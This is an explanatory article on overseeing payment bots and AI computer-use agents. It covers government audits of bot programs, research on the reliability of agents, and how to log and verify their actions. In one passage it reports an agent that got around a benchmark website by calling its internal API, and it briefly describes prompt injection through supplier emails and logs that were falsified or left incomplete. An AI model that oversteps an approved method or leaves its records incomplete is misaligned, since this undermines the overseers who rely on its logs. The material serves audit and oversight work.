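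The GSA Office of Inspector General examined the security of the program between October 2022 and March 2024. In December 2022 GSA had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. Its policy called for three forms of monitoring, and GSA carried out none of them:

- Baseline monitoring was supposed to alert managers if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than its authorisation allowed. GSA never developed the ability to do this.
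- Bot custodians, the employees who run the bots, were supposed to review the activity logs every week. GSA had never given them access to the logs.
- An annual review was supposed to examine each bot's security and activities and decide whether GSA should keep using it. GSA did not complete these reviews.

The failure of the weekly reviews is the most revealing. The logs would not open, and anyone who attempted the first review would have discovered this. Either nobody attempted one, or somebody complained and nobody fixed the problem.

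The auditors also looked at GSA's system security plans, which describe how the agency protects each of its IT systems. The policy required each plan to list the bots that used the system and the data that flowed to and from them. The auditors chose 20 active bots, by judgement rather than at random, which used 16 systems. None of the 16 plans met the policy's requirement, and seven did not mention bots at all. Ten failed to list and authorise the bots' accounts, which US agencies call non-person entities. Because the sample was not random, the auditors do not extend the result to all 21 systems that bots used, but this makes little practical difference because they read the plans for 16 of them.

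If the security plan for the accounting software omits AP-BOT, the system's administrator may not know that an upgrade could break a bot, or that the account changing bank details at night belongs to one.

Finally, the auditors found that GSA had been slow to remove people's access to retired bots. It removed access late for 55 of the 56 custodians assigned to its 24 retired bots. For almost ten months, seven custodians kept access to a retired bot that had handled sensitive personal information. Eight custodians still had access when the auditors asked, and GSA then promptly removed it. The 13 developers of the retired bots had kept all their access to the bots and to the systems and data behind them. The program's director said nobody had considered how to retire bots when the program was set up. The auditors did not report any misuse of this access.

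### GSA removed the requirements

GSA's managers told the auditors that many of the security requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA removed the baseline monitoring, weekly log reviews and annual reviews from the policy. When it learned about the incomplete security plans, it changed the requirement to update them to "suggested actions".

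The auditors objected mainly that GSA dropped the monitoring requirements without replacing them with something more practical or first assessing which risks they had covered. In their account, GSA weakened the rules in reaction to their questions. There was some case for removing a control that nobody carried out, since it protected nothing and could lead a manager who read the policy to believe that somebody was checking the logs. Weekly reviews for 119 bots would also have taken a lot of staff time.

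GSA accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It maintained that its policy updates ensured that bots operated securely. The auditors had warned that a bot could damage thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA replied that its controls made this "technically impossible" and that a bot could not delete or overwrite data unless specifically programmed to. But a faulty script can program a bot to do so by mistake. The auditors answered that they had taken the risk from the guide issued by GSA's own Community of Practice and had presented it as background, not as a finding.

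GSA had a better argument about late removal. The auditors counted removal as late if access lasted more than 14 days after a bot's retirement. GSA pointed out that its policy only required someone to notify the account managers within 14 days, and said it disabled retired bots promptly anyway. On that reading, some of the 55 cases might not have broken the rule. But the policy's wording does not excuse a ten-month delay, and disabling a bot does not by itself remove a person's access to the systems it used. GSA also had difficulty proving what it had done, because staff had requested removals through informal channels and could not produce confirmation for three custodians.

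GSA relented on the security plans and promised to restore the requirement. Progress has been slow. According to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026), four of the seven recommendations were still open on 31 March 2026, and GSA had postponed their due date from 31 July 2025 to 31 August 2026. GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists the same four.

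The three closed recommendations asked GSA to change its security approval process for bots so that it required updated security plans and prompted system owners to consider their controls, and to create a process for removing people's access. The four open ones ask GSA to assess whether its monitoring works, enforce the policy, and check existing security plans for missing bots and outdated controls.

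### Missing logs at HUD

Companies rarely publish their internal audits, so most of the public evidence comes from government. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had a much smaller program than GSA, and its inspector general found some of the same faults. The inspector general's report, *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), says that HUD's bot software could store the logs of all bots in one place, but HUD did not use this function. Neither HUD's officials nor the contractor who administered the system knew that it was not storing the logs.

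Evaluators found that HUD's technology office did not know what its bots were doing. The office reported 14 bots in live use, but the evaluators could confirm only seven with the departments that were supposed to be using them. Of the other seven, two had never gone into use, three were finished but idle, and two were parts of a process that the office had counted more than once. Another bot was doing live work in an environment meant only for development and testing. The COSO paper's comparison between the inventory and the bots in use is meant to catch such problems, and it might have taken little work here.

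The evaluators examined the records of five recent bots in detail, and all five lacked documents or approvals that HUD policy required. One employee who had received access to test a bot still had that access more than two years after HUD abandoned the project. HUD's first list of who had access to the system omitted five users' write permissions.

HUD also had a rule that would have stopped Keller. If an employee started a bot, the bot had to work under that employee's login. HUD OIG found one bot that logged in to a database with a machine account instead. The database could not readily show which employee was behind a search, and employees could potentially have used the bot to see information they weren't authorized to see. HUD said the bot predated the rule and agreed that this should not happen, but had not corrected the bot by the time of the evaluation.

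The evaluation also shows why the COSO list begins by asking whether existing software could do the job. HUD reportedly spent at least $489,885 on a bot to email employees who were overdue for security training, and expected it to save 100 hours a year. The evaluators thought HUD could have done the same with the spreadsheet and email programs it already had. Using those programs would also have avoided the need for a bot login, logs and a custodian.

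Auditors again found weak governance at the IRS, the US tax agency. TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020) concluded that the automation program lacked an effective governance structure and a suitable method for developing bots. The IRS agreed with all of its recommendations. One IRS bot gathered information from outside websites to help staff decide whether a company was fit to receive a government contract. The auditors did not independently check whether its results were accurate.

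The GSA and HUD reviews relied on policies, access records, interviews and demonstrations, and did not repeat the bots' work either. HUD OIG mentions in a footnote that one bot reportedly produced inaccurate results and that its user might go back to doing the work by hand. These audits are therefore good evidence that safeguards were missing, but they don't show how many wrong entries the bots made.

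## Which of these lessons apply to AI agents that choose their own clicks?

Suppose the company with the payment bot replaces AP-BOT with an AI agent. Someone types "update Northgate Paper's bank details and pay invoice 7731", and the agent works out the clicks. Most of what auditors demanded of AP-BOT still makes sense for the agent. But a few of their demands, including those that made bots easy to audit, only worked because AP-BOT followed a script.

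### Controls that never depended on the script

The lessons about keeping an inventory, removing old access and planning for incidents also apply to AI agents. They concern accounts that can act on the company's systems, and it hardly matters how the program behind an account chooses its next click. GSA was late in removing access for retired bots, which would have been the same problem if the bots had been agents.

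An inventory of agents is harder to keep than an inventory of bots. Building a bot is a project that leaves behind a script, some emails and usually a bill, whereas an employee can start an agent by typing a sentence. HUD lost track even of its bots. For agents, it is probably better to start from the logins and subscriptions the company pays for than from what departments report.

Staff also have to be able to take over when the agent fails. At KAS Bank, employees kept some practice because they repaired the items the bots rejected. An agent may handle many of those exceptions too, and staff would then lose that practice.

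The rule of segregating duties still applies, but more people can get around it. Keller needed access to the bot's spreadsheet to insert a private account number. If an agent reads supplier emails, anyone who can send one can add text to its input. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent's observations can mix the user's wishes with deceptive prompts and text an attacker controls.

### What counts as a change

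Change management for a bot covers its script, but for an agent it has to cover the model, the instructions, the tools the agent may use and the program that carries out its clicks. Chen and colleagues treat maintenance as a separate stage, in which models, interfaces and tools drift after release. They also distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where its cause arose. For example, a wrong payment in March may result from a new model introduced in February.

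The process in the COSO paper starts with a written request from somebody who wants a change. The provider of an agent's model can retire it, and the company then has to switch to another model even if nobody requested the change.

An agent's instructions deserve the same care as code. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, then rewrote the task descriptions to state explicitly what would count as success. The share of tasks that a GPT-5-based agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The researchers took the missing details from the benchmark's own grading code, so a company would need someone who knows exactly what a correct result looks like. If a few added words can help this much, a careless edit can presumably do comparable harm,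 so someone other than the writer should approve each edit before the agent uses it.

In *EnvOS*, a study of agents in software that changes while they work, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) used strict change control. Before each main series of runs, they stored digital fingerprints of their code and recorded which model they were requesting. Their software would not start if anything differed. One of their own edits to a file triggered this check and delayed a series for about nine hours.

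Even so, they could not record the built-in system prompt and default settings of the command-line program they used to reach the Claude models. Similarly, a company can fix the name of the model it asks for, but it can't inspect everything the provider runs under that name, so it should periodically repeat a set of test tasks even when it has changed nothing itself.

### Running the same task again

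Reviewers can approve the steps beforehand and reproduce the run afterwards only if there is a fixed script. An agent that chooses its own clicks has no such script, so a second run may go differently.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a strong GPT-5 agent attempt each OSWorld task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. So on about 42% of the tasks, the same agent with the same instructions sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

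Average pass rates hide differences between runs. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested the small model GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks, using only screenshots. It passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. About 24 tasks went from pass to fail, and as many went from fail to pass. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found inconsistent results over five runs of 87 agent tasks, in which a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

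Removing the randomness from three smaller open models did not reliably make them solve tasks more consistently. A language model normally draws each word from a range of likely ones, but its operator can make it always take the most likely. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this, and also prevented other traffic on the server from affecting the output. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two of the models (from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%) and fell for the third (from 22.2% to 16.6%). Making each agent follow the same written plan in every run did not reliably help either. Some variation remains because the computer is never in quite the same state twice, and a small difference on the screen can lead the agent to act differently.

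Agents that choose their own clicks lack much of what made bots easy to audit. One successful test is weak evidence that an agent will handle the next invoice correctly, so auditors must again sample finished work, as they would with a clerk. Testing before release also takes more runs. An agent that gets a task right 95% of the time will pass ten tests in a row about 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in 20 runs, a company would need 59 passes in a row, and would have to repeat the tests after each change of model.

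Watching for unusually long or short runs still works, but it catches fewer faults. An agent's runs vary in length even when nothing is wrong, so the normal range is wider and more faulty runs fall within it.

A manager can still approve limits beforehand on which applications the agent may open, which suppliers it may pay and how much. Approving the agent's method is harder. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) describes a benchmark task in which GPT-5.5 was supposed to book a hotel suite on a website. Instead, it read the site's source code, found the internal API and sent the reservation directly to it. A manager who had approved "books rooms through the website" would not have expected this. Steelman Labs is developing a competing kind of agent, so it has a reason to emphasize such cases.

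### Do agents cope with moved buttons?

The best argument for replacing bots with agents is easier maintenance. An agent that finds "Save and close" where "Save" used to be can read the new label and press the button. Researchers have promoted language models as the next stage of RPA since at least *ProAgent* (2023), which proposed the name "agentic process automation".

Schulz and colleagues, whose bot fetched breast-examination reports from a laboratory's portal, ran an agent on the same patients on the same days. It is one of the few direct comparisons on real office work:

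| | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about which documents to download | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed, of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Documents wrongly downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | 3.0 cents | 18.7 cents |

The agent missed all five reports in the first round. A week later it found every one, and the researchers do not know why. The bot's five errors came from one piece of code that sometimes picked the wrong part of the page. The bot's developers found the fault in the logs and fixed it, and the error did not return in later tests. The paper reports a 100% rate of complete downloads for the agent, which is hard to reconcile with the five reports it missed.

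The comparison is less fair to agents than it looks. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model well behind Google's current ones. More importantly, the portal's layout never changed, so the comparison didn't test the adaptability that is supposed to justify the agent's price. The agent cost 15.7 cents more per report to run. If repairing the bot after a layout change cost 200 dollars, the agent would have been cheaper only if the clinic fetched fewer than about 1,300 reports between such changes.

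Other experiments did alter the interface, and agents coped worse than the argument suggests. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), disturbances to the interface lowered every agent's success rate. For agents on desktops and websites, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts fell by 13.8% to 42.9% in relative terms, so an agent that had solved 70% of tasks would have solved about 40% to 60%. Unsafe behaviour also increased. Agents that received structured information about the page as well as a picture were not consistently more robust.

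When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made purely cosmetic changes to the screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell slightly, from 70.2% to 67.5%, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 showed a smaller drop, which may be due to chance, and the Kimi model showed hardly any. These effects are modest, whereas a bot that finds its fields by position could fail completely after a much smaller change.

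Timing is a weakness specific to agents. An agent looks at a screenshot, thinks for some seconds and then clicks on a position in that screenshot, even though the page may have changed since. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests what happens when it does. In one test, a login code changed from 5858 to 2860 while the agent was deciding, and the agent entered 5858. In another, a change elsewhere on the page moved the target, so the position the agent had chosen was no longer correct. A bot that looks up its target by label, such as "Save", at the moment of clicking would still have found it. Agents may therefore cope better with a button that moved last week than with one that moves while they are deciding.

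*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that robustness tests mostly use artificial or temporary disturbances, while real applications have lasting differences between users because each person's history and records shape what appears. An agent that works under the developer's login may do worse under Okafor's. The Japanese ministry reported the same problem with bots on shared computers.

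Agents probably reduce the work of repairing selectors, but retesting replaces much of that work, and some breakdowns become silent failures. If the "Save" button is gone, a bot stops, while an agent looks for the nearest equivalent. Choosing "Save and close" saves a developer an hour's work, but if the agent chooses "Save as draft", the invoice isn't submitted and the run is still recorded as a success.

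### Fifty steps in a row

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is

*0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61*

or about 61%. Over 300 steps it falls to about 5%.

Independence is a simplification, and it fails in both directions. An agent that clicks the wrong menu can notice and go back, so one wrong step need not ruin the task. But an agent that copies the wrong account number at step 5 may perform the next 45 steps flawlessly and still pay the wrong supplier. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, describes two further ways in which errors are linked. The original goal has less and less influence as messages and intermediate results pile up, and agents tend to repeat an earlier plan without taking in the result that should have changed it.

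Tasks also differ in difficulty, as the repeated OSWorld runs show. GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. If every task had the same chance of success, it would have solved only 19% of them three times out of three. It solved 45.4%, because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A company therefore learns more from the success rate on its own invoices than from an average over all kinds of tasks.

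Agents now get high average scores on short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, from a single run. Long tasks remain much harder. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 long tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. One of the benchmark's two scores counts the tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, and the other gives credit for the share of checkpoints passed.

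By July 2026 the best agent had completed 20.6% of the tasks. As of late August, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.33% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.67%. In September OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score would be about 28 points above Opus 5's if it counts completed tasks, but about 5 points below if it is a partial score.

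The gap between Opus 5's two scores is as relevant to oversight as either score. An agent that passes most checkpoints and then fails leaves a task partly done. In accounts payable, it could save new bank details but leave the invoice unpaid, or pay the invoice without first making the necessary correction.

*OSWorld2.0* attributes the failures more to agents losing track of constraints, guessing when they should have asked, and skipping checks than to clumsy clicking. Agents also missed information that arrived during the task, a problem that EnvOS isolates.

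### When the facts change during the task

In the main EnvOS experiment, an agent has to book a patient into a clinic session. It reads the patient's email, checks a calendar and looks up the session's location on the booking portal. Once the portal has shown the location and the agent moves on to the booking form, the software changes the location in its database without notice. The session list stays available and now shows the new location. An agent that relies on what it read earlier books the wrong clinic, even though all its clicks work.

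Kadu and colleagues kept this change the same and varied only what the agent saw before confirming. In an early series of ten pairs, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0 times when nothing extra appeared and 10 times when the review step showed the current record. The researchers use that series only as a source of hypotheses. Their conclusions rest on later series, for which they had fixed the rules beforehand. These included a second task, in which the agent approves an insurance claim and the policy's limit changes after the agent has read it:

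| Task and model | Nothing extra shown | Reminder and link | Current record shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

The reminder told the agent which session to verify and linked to the page, but the agent followed the link in only one of 16 runs. Showing the location itself worked far better, and the difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests in the paper. Sonnet 5's gain was significant in its own planned test but not after the same correction, and Gemini's was not significant even before correction.

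Opus 5 looks careless in the first row but careful in the second. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because the insurance task's instructions explicitly mentioned the policy in force at approval. Opus 5 looked the policy up again in all ten runs where nothing extra appeared, but Sonnet 5, with the same instructions, did so in only one of ten.

The experiment used an invented workplace with two tasks and one run per condition, which is little evidence given how much runs vary. The agents received the text of each page and a list of its elements along with the screenshot, and could take at most 48 actions on the clinic task. Showing the location also saved the agent some steps, and the study can't separate that benefit from the effect of seeing the new value. No model was tested on a version with screenshots alone, because some pages did not fit on the screen. The study also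 doesn't measure how often facts change during real office work.

Bots also have a gap between reading a value and acting on it, but an agent that takes 207 seconds where a bot takes 16 leaves far more time for somebody else to edit the record. In accounts payable, the equivalent of the successful condition is a payment page that displays the bank account on file at that moment. A company can add this to software it controls. On a customer's portal, it can only tell the agent to reopen the record just before submitting anything, then test whether the model it uses does so.

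## What must be logged so that someone can reconstruct what the agent did?

An auditor can't reproduce an agent's run from a script, so the record made during the run must contain everything the auditor will need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, its actions with their parameters, the outcomes, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. For an agent that works through screens, the difficult part is linking these items so that an auditor can trace a click to a change in the accounts.

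### From a click to a changed bank account

Suppose the agent repeats the Northgate Paper task in a smaller window, and the click log contains this line:

```
left_click   412, 618   clicked at (412, 618)
```

The line is not yet evidence that a bank account changed. For that, "Save" must have been at that position when the click arrived, and the button must have been active. The form must have shown Northgate Paper's record with the new number in it. The accounting software must then have accepted the change and put it into force, instead of holding it for a second approval. Each of these facts has to come from another layer of the record:

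| Layer | What it might contain for this step | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input event | Left click at 412, 618, at 10:02:13 | What was at that position |
| Screenshots | The supplier's page, then a "Saved" message | Anything off the screen, or that changed between pictures |
| Element clicked | Button "Save", enabled | What the form contained, and whether the software accepted it |
| Stated reason | "The new number matches the supplier's email" | Whether the number does match |
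| Application's own log | Change C-5519 to supplier 2208, by AP-AGENT | Why the agent made the change, and sometimes the old value |
| Business event | Northgate Paper's account replaced after an email, with a manager's approval | Which steps the agent took |

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, point out that a raw click "carries no intent on its own". Their software gives a vision model the screenshots from just before and after each click to identify what changed. A log also needs both screenshots, because the earlier one was taken before the form was saved and can't show the save, while the later one may no longer show the old account number.

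A model's stated reasoning is an incomplete record of how it decided, so an auditor should check it against the other layers of the log.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording that an action happened and recording enough to reconstruct it. Its example is a log that records an agent's database call but omits the query and the data returned. An entry that reads "typed into a field" but omits the text has the same defect. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product logs every action even if an auditor couldn't find out which account number the agent typed.

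The application's own log is usually the best evidence that a change took place, because the agent did not write it. But when a supplier's agent works in a customer's web portal, that log belongs to the customer, and the supplier's staff may have only a screenshot and a confirmation number.

### How clicks become tasks

Researchers met the same problem when they recorded office workers to build bots. *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs* (Abb and Rehse, 2022) compared 12 ways of recording such work. Six items appeared in more than half of them: the type of action, the element, the application, the element's place within the application, the time and the text entered. The text appeared in only slightly more than half.

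Most of the logs also lacked a case identifier, a label showing which events belong to the same piece of work. Users of the nine commercial tools that Abb and Rehse examined had to add this label and any business context by hand. A recording of 2,000 clicks might therefore not show which ones concerned supplier 2208.

Software can sometimes recover the missing labels by looking for repetition. *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a worker who enters two people's details in a web form. The software removes the names, dates and phone numbers, leaving only the kind of action and where it took place. It then draws a graph with an arrow from each action to the next. After entering the first person's details, the worker presses "Submit" and then "New Record", so an arrow leads from the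 end of the form back to its beginning, and the software cuts the log there. This works even though the worker fills in the fields in a different order the second time.

This method suits routine work because it needs a task to recur. A change of bank details may happen once in a session, but an auditor probably cares more about it than about 40 ordinary invoices. Many other methods rely on each task having a unique first and last action, according to *Resolving Uncertain Case Identifiers in Interaction Logs* (2022). That assumption would fail if an agent left a form half finished to reread an email and never returned to the form.

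Language models handle mixed work better. Jiang and colleagues cut recordings of single tasks into pieces and shuffled them together. Their software sorted the activities back into tasks with an agreement score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was less successful at reconstructing the steps within tasks, recovering 74.9% of them, though the best earlier method recovered only 30.3%. An auditor could use such software to find the part of a recording that deals with suppliers. But a summary that doesn't mention the bank details wouldn't establish that nobody touched them, because that step could be among the quarter that the software missed.

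Even correctly grouped clicks must be linked to the company's records. *Bot Log Mining*, by Egger, ter Hofstede and colleagues, gives the example of a monthly payroll in which a bot does the calculation and fails 80% of the time. The payroll system's log shows that the calculation failed, and the bot's log shows that it could not open a spreadsheet. Someone has to merge the two logs to see how the spreadsheet problem affects the payroll. The researchers' software merges them by matching a "connecting attribute", such as a document number, that appears in both. In all three leading RPA products they examined, developers had to add this attribute themselves.

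A log may need to link an event to more than one case. Abb and Rehse (2024), in *Process-related user interaction logs*, note that events in real systems often relate to several things. If an agent ticks 12 invoices and presses "Pay", that click belongs to all 12, but the standard log format can assign it to only one case. Newer formats let a single event point to several objects.

Agents are easier to log than people in one respect. The program that runs the agent receives the task at the start, so it can attach the task number to every action, and add the supplier and invoice once the agent has opened them. Recording these details at the time is more reliable than having another model infer them six months later.

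### What Tactile keeps

Tactile, the software layer that Liu and colleagues built to read the accessibility tree first, divides each step of the agent's work into four parts and records all of them:

- **Observed:** the elements and text found on the screen, with the source of each
- **Selected:** the target the agent chose from among them
- **Executed:** the action, and whether Tactile pressed the element directly or clicked a position
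- **Verified:** what had changed when Tactile looked again, such as a field's value or a closed window

A busy screen contains too much to show the model in full. In a recorded run of an agent scheduling a Zoom meeting, the application had 468 elements while the date picker was open. Tactile gives the model a shortened list and stores the full observation separately.

Keeping both versions lets a developer explain a mistake. If the agent picks the wrong supplier, the right one may have been absent from the screen, or Tactile may have left it off the short list or ranked it too low. Each case needs a different fix, and a developer who sees only the final click can't tell which one occurred.

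When Tactile cannot confirm a result, it records the verification as weak and does not count the step as confirmed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some applications give no reliable sign of success. Even a good check covers only what the screen shows, so an overseer who sees that an agent got a "Saved" message in accounting software should look for the change in the software's records.

Investigators can reconstruct a run much more fully when someone controls the whole environment. In EnvOS, a study of agents in software that changes during a task, Kadu and colleagues rebuilt 48 runs from the raw evidence, including database snapshots, page requests and an event log. They checked the original verdicts only at the end, and the rebuilt outcomes matched in all 48 runs. The evidence also established the order of events: the software served the old value, the value changed, and then the agent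 submitted its work. An investigator could therefore distinguish an agent that relied on an outdated page from one that misread a current page. A company whose agent uses a customer's portal will rarely get the portal's request log, but it can at least keep the screenshot from which the agent took each important value.

### One full log entry

Using Tactile's four parts, a complete entry for the bank-details change could look like this. The details are invented.

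```
ENTRY 6                 12 November 2026
task                    AP-3391: change bank details of supplier 2208,
                        pay invoice 7731
asked by                D. Okafor
agent                   release 52 (model, instructions and tools on file)
login                   AP-AGENT

observed    10:02:09    window "Supplier 2208, Northgate Paper"
   on file              DE75 5121 0800 1245 1261 99
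   in the form          DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03
   screenshot           S-0611, fingerprint 5b1e...c4
selected                button "Save", enabled, from accessibility tree
   stated reason        "The new number matches the supplier's email."
executed    10:02:13    left click at 412, 618; click performed
verified    10:02:21    reopened supplier's page; new number on file
   screenshot           S-0612, fingerprint e07a...19

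accounting software     change C-5519, 10:02:14, by AP-AGENT
business event          supplier's bank account replaced, in force
   source               email M-88213
   approval             A-207, M. Keller, 09:55, for supplier 2208
                        and account DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03

previous hash           91d3...7e
hash                    c2f8...05
```

The approval names the new account number. If Keller had approved only "an update to Northgate Paper's bank details", the approval would also have covered a change to a fraudster's account. The release number lets an auditor look up which model and instructions were in use that day. The agent uses its own login, which the company has to deliberately choose to give it.

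The agent's program wrote nearly all of this entry, including the line about change C-5519, which it copied from the accounting software. The copies are useful mainly for finding the original records, so an auditor should look up C-5519 in the accounting software and A-207 in the system that stores approvals.

Scrolling and opening menus don't need this much detail. A company could keep one line for each of those actions and write full entries for anything that changes a record, sends a message or moves money.

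### What a hash chain can and cannot prove

The last two lines of the entry protect it against later editing. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and a change of one character produces a completely different code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

*h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record(i))*

Here H is the hash function, record(i) is entry number i, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If someone later alters the old account number in entry 6, the entry no longer matches its code. If they recalculate that code, entry 7 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which actions agents may take, also numbers its entries. Its checking program recalculates the whole chain and reports the first break, including whether a number is missing.

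Someone who controls the whole log can defeat this by recalculating every later code. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, states that its own log has this weakness. It also notes that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. If someone deletes everything after entry 6 in the Northgate Paper log, the record of the payment disappears, and the six remaining entries still pass the check.

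The usual remedy is to send the latest code and the number of entries to an outside auditor at regular intervals. If the auditor received "10 entries, ending in 44ab...d1" at 10:05, a log that later contains only six entries is missing entries.

Protecting a log from tampering doesn't make its entries true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and then made the program that ran the agent write false records. In 14 runs the program left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it recorded a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times because nobody had changed the records after the program wrote them.

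Records can be wrong without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues also ran SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, without modification. When the model asked for several actions in one reply, the program rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, records from 19 of 28 runs looked complete but lacked actions the model had requested.

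### A second record that the agent does not write

Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps because they had kept a separate ledger outside the program that ran the agent, at the points where it exchanged messages with the model and acted on the computer. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the ledger with the agent's record exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In the 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the program that ran the agent wrote the record. These experiments used coding agents, but the problem is not specific to code.

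Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general version of this point. Suppose that in November an agent changed two suppliers' bank details, both with approval, and logged both changes. If it had also changed a third supplier's details without approval and not logged it, the log would be identical. No method of reading that log alone can therefore show that every change had approval. Adding signatures or a hash chain doesn't help, because the log has no entry for a third change in either case.

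According to Zhao, a claim about an agent is checkable only if it specifies in advance the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "A person approves every bank change" specifies none of these properly. A better version is "For every change the agent made to a supplier's bank account in November, the approval system holds an earlier approval that names the supplier and the new account". An auditor can test that claim with the agent's log, the approval system's records and the accounting software's list of changes, provided the people who run the agent can't edit the last two.

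The auditor then compares the logs in both directions. A change in the accounting software with no matching agent entry means the agent's log is incomplete or someone else used the login. An agent entry with no matching change means the save failed or the entry is false. If the approval system lost its records for one afternoon, Zhao would call the affected changes undecidable and report the loss as a separate fault, without assuming that anybody broke the rule.

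Zhao tested none of this on a real agent, and illustrates it with an invented firm whose agent logs three emails while the mail system records four. Even with this second record, the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the extra email, because a person may have used the same account.

### Other people's data in the screenshots

A full record takes up storage, but the bigger problem is that it can capture private information. A screenshot of the supplier list shows the bank details of companies that have nothing to do with the task. If a colleague's message pops up while the agent is working, the log contains that too. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that systems for storing agents' records support redaction, retention limits or summaries for this reason.

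It is safest to mask screenshots before they reach the log, for instance by saving only the window the agent is using. But masking can remove evidence. Cropping may cut out a pop-up that caused a click to miss its target, and a log that masks all account numbers can't show whether the agent typed the right one. In accounts payable, a reasonable compromise is to store the full numbers in a restricted part of the log entry and show most readers only the last four digits.

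Access to an agent's screenshots also needs rules, because together they may reveal more than any single employee's login does. People who use the recorded computer should know about the recording. *cotomi Act* (2026), a system that learns office tasks by watching people work, leaves its recorder off until the user consents and lets the user pause it at any time. This works for an employee at their own desk, but it gives no control to a supplier whose details appear on the screen.

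How long logs are kept should depend on how long errors take to discover. A supplier may not complain until an invoice is 30 days overdue, and the annual audit may come a year after the payment. The written entry can be kept until the audit, while most screenshots can be deleted earlier.

Deleting an image from a log entry breaks the hash chain if the chain was calculated from the image itself. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from fingerprints of the content and storing the content in separate encrypted columns. The system can clear those columns after the retention period, and the chain still passes its check. The log then proves that the agent took a decision and when, but no longer shows the details. This is less private for short items than for images. Someone could try likely account numbers until one matched the stored fingerprint, unless the system had mixed a secret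 value into the fingerprint and deleted that value as well.

### What products log by default

Among the products described here, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, keeps the most detailed record of an agent's screen work. According to Microsoft, its advanced log contains each action's type, coordinates and time, a screenshot for each step, the applications visited and the credentials used. The log is on by default, but it deletes entries after seven days unless an administrator changes the setting. Microsoft says it keeps audit logs of its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, for 180 days by default. A company that discovers after a month that its agent made a wrong payment may have already lost the agent's detailed log.

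Administrators can store the advanced log without screenshots, but the agent's ordinary transcripts still include them, so this setting alone does not solve the privacy problem. According to Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, only the agent's owner can open the screenshots in its history. This protects bystanders but can hinder a review of the owner's own work. Sending the logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, is optional.

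Anthropic's Claude Cowork exports no monitoring data until an administrator specifies where to send it. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the exported events contain only metadata by default, such as which tool Claude used, whether it succeeded and whether the user approved the action. Exporting the text of prompts and the details of each action requires a further setting, which does not apply to sessions started on the web or in the mobile app. Every event carries a number that links it to the prompt that caused it, which is the case identifier that most recordings of office workers lacked. But if the prompt was "pay these 40 invoices", someone still has to work out which event belongs to which invoice.

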